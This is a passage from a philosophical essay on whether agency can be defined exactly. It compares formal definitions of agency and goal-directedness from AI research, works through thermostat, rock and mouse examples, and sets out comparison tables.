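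Some critics replied that this underrates the concept of fitness. Biologists can define it as the expected number of an organism's descendants and have built a successful mathematical theory around it, though they cannot easily calculate it for a particular animal. A theory of agents in general might also be simple even if every actual agent is complicated, just as the laws that shape coastlines are much simpler than the coastline of Africa. Ngo later narrowed his claim, accepting that a concept like fitness is useful in ordinary cases but doubting that it makes sense in extreme ones. It is hard to say what a perfectly fit organism or, perhaps, a perfectly rational agent would be.

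*Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, records that the participants could not agree on what they were disagreeing about. Rohin Shah suggested asking whether any theory of rationality is precise enough for people to build further layers of theory on it, as programmers add two numbers without thinking about circuits. He guessed that none would be. Ngo has since written, in a comment on Alex_Altair's post *Agent foundations* (2025), that he now holds something close to the realism he had criticised.

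Whoever is right, momentum and fitness are both descriptive concepts. Ngo's question is about how many things a concept depends on, and would arise even if rationality had nothing to do with norms.

### What seems to make exactness possible

The table compares five concepts by what people can check a definition against.

| Concept | A norm? | What a definition has to fit | How well these agree |
|---|---|---|---|
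| Temperature | No | Feelings of hot and cold, many kinds of thermometer, heat engines | Very closely, after correction |
| Deductive validity | Yes, on the usual view | Judgements about arguments, rules of proof, interpretations | Exactly, for basic logic |
| Species | No | Interbreeding, ancestry, appearance | Only roughly |
| Knowledge | Disputed | Mostly judgements about cases | Well on many cases, but no definition fits them all |
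| Rational choice | Yes | Judgements about cases, axioms, how well people do | Well in everyday choices, badly in Newcomb's problem |

A concept seems easier to define exactly when people have several independent ways of checking a definition and the results converge. It also helps if the concept depends on only a few things, and if people will let a good definition overrule some of their earlier judgements. Whether the concept is a norm matters less, and predicts little about whether it can be defined exactly.

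The sources of evidence about someone's goals are less independent than they first appear. Water contracts as it warms from 0 to 4°C, so a water thermometer runs backwards over that range. Experimenters could discover this because mercury and air expand over the same range. The perverse account of Ana reverses her choices, words and feelings together, so they still agree and can't be used to check one another. The evolutionary evidence about hunger comes closer to being an independent check.

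## Formal definitions of agency and where rationality enters them

Since 2022, researchers in AI and artificial life have published several exact definitions of agency that a computer could apply, at least in simple cases. All of them draw on Dennett, but they treat his assumption that agents are rational in different ways. If the indefinability claim is right, the definitions should become vague exactly where they handle that assumption.

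### Rationality as a requirement

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a machine that has internal states. At each step it produces an output that depends only on its current state, receives an input and moves to a new state. An interpreter then supplies a decision problem: some hidden conditions, how actions change them, what inputs they produce, and a reward for each action in each condition. The interpreter also assigns to each internal state a set of probabilities for the hidden conditions, which count as the machine's beliefs. The machine and its interpretation together make an agent if they meet two requirements:

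- When an input moves the machine to a new state, the beliefs assigned to that state are the ones that Bayes' theorem yields from the old beliefs and the input.
- In every state, the machine's output is the optimal action given the beliefs assigned to that state.

In their example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the interpreter reads as the probability that the hidden condition is A and not B. The machine takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, which is the best policy for a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. Suppose the number is 0, so the machine is sure of B and takes action 1. In Sondik's problem, this action turns B into A half the time. An input then arrives that A produces with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.6. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of A should now be

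(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

The machine's own rule for changing its number does take it from 0 to 0.25.

The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct, since the hidden conditions need not match anything in the machine's real surroundings. The definition therefore requires a very strict version of Davidson's principle of coherence, but not his principle of correspondence. A machine that reasons approximately or chooses at random does not qualify. If one state and one input can lead to either of two new states, Bayes' theorem gives both the same beliefs, so both must produce the same action. We could not credit Ana with ordinary beliefs and goals under this definition, because she forgets things and miscalculates. Biehl and Virgo offer it as one exact notion of an agent and expect other assumptions to lead to other notions. They do not argue that all agents are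 rational, or even that all agents have beliefs and goals.

The definition is also too lenient. An interpreter can treat the machine's internal state as the hidden condition and reward the machine for whatever it does in that state. Every deterministic machine then qualifies, just as the greedy planner fitted everything Ana did. McGregor and colleagues' framework has the same feature, and they describe a system as behaving like an agent only relative to a stated theory of rationality.

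In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues no longer require optimal action. An observer picks a "good set" of states, such as those in which a thermostat's room is between 19 and 25°C. The thermostat is a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it keeps the room in that range indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates consistently as inputs arrive. Coherent belief therefore follows from success at a task and does not have to be assumed. These beliefs are sets of possibilities rather than probabilities, and they may be trivial.

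Virgo and colleagues write that the good set concerns what *should* happen, and that the observer imposes it. But the theorem depends little on this "should". Anyone can check whether a room stays between 19 and 25°C without having a view on how warm it should be.

### Rationality as a matter of degree

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They ask how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The predictions come from the noisy-choice formula, with β set to whatever value fits the behaviour best. For a single decision, the score is

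MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

where π_β(*d* | *s*) is the probability that the formula gives to action *d* in situation *s*, *n* is the number of available actions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". For each level of success, the formula gives the most random behaviour that would achieve it, and so assumes as little as possible about the system.

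Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let cheese be worth 1 and no cheese −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, at which the formula also predicts 80 per cent, and the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that went left or right at random would score 0.

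Rationality is now estimated from the data, as the parameter β. But β can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest giving a minus sign to any behaviour that does worse than chance, but they leave the sign out for simplicity. Without it, the score measures whether the mouse's behaviour depends systematically on the cheese, not whether the mouse wants the cheese. The assumption that desires tend to lead people towards what they want, which excluded the perverse account of Ana, is therefore optional here.

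MacDermott and colleagues scored agents for goal-directedness as they moved optimally through a small grid with a cliff along one edge. An agent scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal, but 16.8 when any of three squares did. Many policies do well at an easy task, so success at it is weaker evidence of a goal. The researchers then had a computer search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, and the score stayed between 32 and 36 however many squares counted. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a goal of reaching only those.

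The user has to choose which outcomes the goal may concern. If goals may concern the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend leaving actions out. Some odd results remain even then. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right width to block a pipe scores 0 if it is modelled as able to do only one thing, because *n* is then 1. But if a modeller treats its width as a choice among ten widths, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock scores ln 10, or about 2.3, the highest possible.

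Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise several objections to the measure. If there is no cheese in the maze, all behaviour is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks like pursuing it. This is a minor problem, because the score is then 0, and a low score means only that there is no evidence of a goal. A more serious objection involves two mice. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, working out what either should do requires game theory, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that their measure may be impractical for large problems.

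### Changing course when actions have different effects

Cases like the rock that blocks the pipe led Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) to a different approach in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

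They illustrate the test with a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 chance of cheese, and choosing left gives it 0.3. An experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, and gives it enough trials to learn this. Choosing left is now better, so the mouse passes the test if it switches to left.

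A further experiment separates ends from means. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's final position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. MacDermott's measure cannot always distinguish ends from means. If Ana's choices affect whether she gets tea only by affecting whether the water boils, she will score at least as high for boiling water as for tea.

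Suppose a thermostat switches on a heater whenever the room is below 20°C, and somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. At 17°C the thermostat switches the cooler on and leaves it running as the room gets colder. It has not adapted, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that designed it as an agent. They say the same about most AI systems trained by reward, because the training process adapts but the finished policy usually does not. Like Millikan's account of functions, this traces the goals of simple systems to their history.

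The definition requires a system to adapt but not to adapt well. A mouse that always took the direction *less* likely to lead to cheese would also switch direction when the ice changed, so it would meet the definition. Rationality comes in with Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure identifies agents correctly, which assumes that every agent maximises expected utility, whatever the experimenter changes. The proof also assumes that decisions which can be analysed separately belong to different agents and that connected ones belong to the same agent. When a person and a robot share a single goal, the procedure wrongly counts them as one agent.

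*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adds to this definition the requirement that the changes maintain or improve the system's performance. The perverse mouse fails this requirement if its objective is to get cheese, but meets it if its objective is to avoid cheese.

### Which goals are meaningful

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that all such definitions depend on choices the definitions do not settle. The paper adapts Barandiaran's conditions into four properties: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. It argues that whether a system has each property depends on a "reference frame". For example, Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

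Their argument about goals has three steps:

1. One can describe any system that produces outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the setting 20°C has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, and a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour at all.
2. To separate these silly goals from meaningful ones, one needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of whether the goal helps with prediction.
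3. The choice of principle is arbitrary, so whether a system has a meaningful goal depends on an arbitrary choice.

The first two steps are convincing and agree with the results about Ana's choices, but the third does not follow. People need some principle to choose among the curves that fit a set of data points, but some principles lead to much better predictions than others. Abel and colleagues themselves ask which ways of selecting a frame are defensible, which would make little sense if all of them were equally good. They argue philosophically and leave a formal proof and a mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

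Rajcic and Søgaard describe a version of the problem that prediction may not solve. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just relief from hunger. Since a goal can always be made more specific, they see no general way to decide how specific the mouse's goal is, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That conclusion is too strong, because an experimenter can swap the cheese for bread and see whether the mouse still runs towards it, though she has to think of the alternatives first.

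Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and another program did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its raw weights. But the tasks only involved sorting points into two groups, which barely counts as a goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that plan.

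### Scales, frames and norms

These definitions are exact once the user has supplied a decision problem, a utility function, a set of variables or a boundary. That choice can change whether a system qualifies as an agent, whereas choosing Celsius or Fahrenheit changes only the number a physicist reports for a temperature. MacDermott and colleagues show that one can draw the same mouse's causal diagram with or without separate variables for how the ice and cheese behave, and that Kenton's procedure identifies an agent only in the diagram that has them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes.

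Speed is a closer comparison because it depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and physicists have a rule for converting between the two. Nobody has published a similar rule for agency, so someone who finds an agent in one frame cannot work out whether it would count as an agent in another.

This dependence does not seem to come from norms. Barzegar and colleagues require only that an agent model its surroundings and use no standard of optimal choice, yet they call their account "eminently perspectival". For them, an atom may be an agent if regarded as made of parts, but not if regarded as a single thing. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that they can clearly measure and change, and whose values do not logically exclude one another. These norms apply to the modeller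 rather than to the system being modelled.

The definitions use the theory of rationality as Marco used his textbook, although the theory looks more like a norm for the agent because Bayes' theorem and expected utility are standards for how to think and choose. One could replace the noisy-choice formula with Tversky's rule about gambles and measure how much better than chance the rule predicts the students' choices. The calculation would be just as exact, and nobody would have to think the students ought to follow the rule.

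Choosing which goals to consider is the hardest part to classify. A modeller who rejects a goal because it predicts badly is applying an ordinary scientific standard, but one who rejects it because nobody could intelligibly want such a thing is relying on the kind of judgement Hurley thought interpreters need. None of these definitions formalises that judgement. MacDermott and colleagues can do without it only because the user has already decided which outcomes matter.

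### Whether the definitions agree

Applying the definitions to the same four cases gives quite different results.

| Case | Biehl and Virgo | MacDermott and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | Agent | High score for keeping the room at the set temperature | Not an agent, unless one includes its design |
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | Agent, trivially | 0, or the maximum if its width counts as a choice | Not an agent |
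| Mouse that goes towards cheese 80% of the time, at random | Not an agent | 0.19 out of 0.69 | Agent if it adapts, though the proof assumes perfect choice |
| Mouse that always runs from cheese | Agent that wants to avoid cheese | 0.69 for getting cheese | Agent if it adapts |

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the definitions address different questions. Biehl and Virgo ask whether a rational interpretation is possible, MacDermott and colleagues ask how well one predicts behavior, and Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if the world changed. But the results do not converge, unlike the readings of different thermometers. MacDermott and colleagues suggest, as future work, scoring systems after an experimenter has changed their surroundings, which would bring their measure closer to Kenton and colleagues' test.

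Carnap's criteria show what each proposal does well.

| Proposal | Similarity to the everyday concept | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biehl and Virgo | Poor: excludes approximate reasoners, includes every deterministic machine | High, given a decision problem and an interpretation | Some: led to the theorem about regulators | Low |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Fair: allows degrees, but gives full marks for systematic failure | High, given the outcomes that may matter | Some: several theorems and small experiments | Fair |
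| Kenton and colleagues | Good for people and rocks, odd for thermostats | High, given the variables | Good: corrects mistakes in models of AI systems | High in words, low as a procedure |
| Abel and colleagues | Good: keeps four familiar conditions | Low so far | Not yet clear | High |

Kenton and colleagues probably have the best account overall. Their main practical result concerns AI systems in which one part chooses actions and another predicts how well they will turn out. Someone who models only the predicting part as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence its reward. Their procedure avoids this mistake by identifying both parts as agents.

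*Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects many criteria and tests, including one that Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. Their test grades a system separately for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, where coherence means that the system's reasoning is rational and consistent. Rationality is then one component of the grade instead of a condition for having a goal. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that approaches based on Dennett's stance can give different answers depending on how much agency the observer assumes. It proposes instead to explain how a system initiates its own actions.

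Every proposed definition of agency is far less fruitful than the concept of temperature. Rohin Shah explains part of the difficulty in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). Suppose "agent" just means a system whose behaviour people can predict by ascribing goals to it. The fact that a system has been predictable so far does not explain why it should remain predictable in circumstances nobody has observed, and people worried about dangerous AI want to know why it should. jbkjr replied that the definition could also require the predictions to hold in new circumstances, but agreed that explaining why they hold would take further assumptions about how the system works. Kenton's test goes some way towards this, since it involves changing the circumstances and seeing whether the system adapts.
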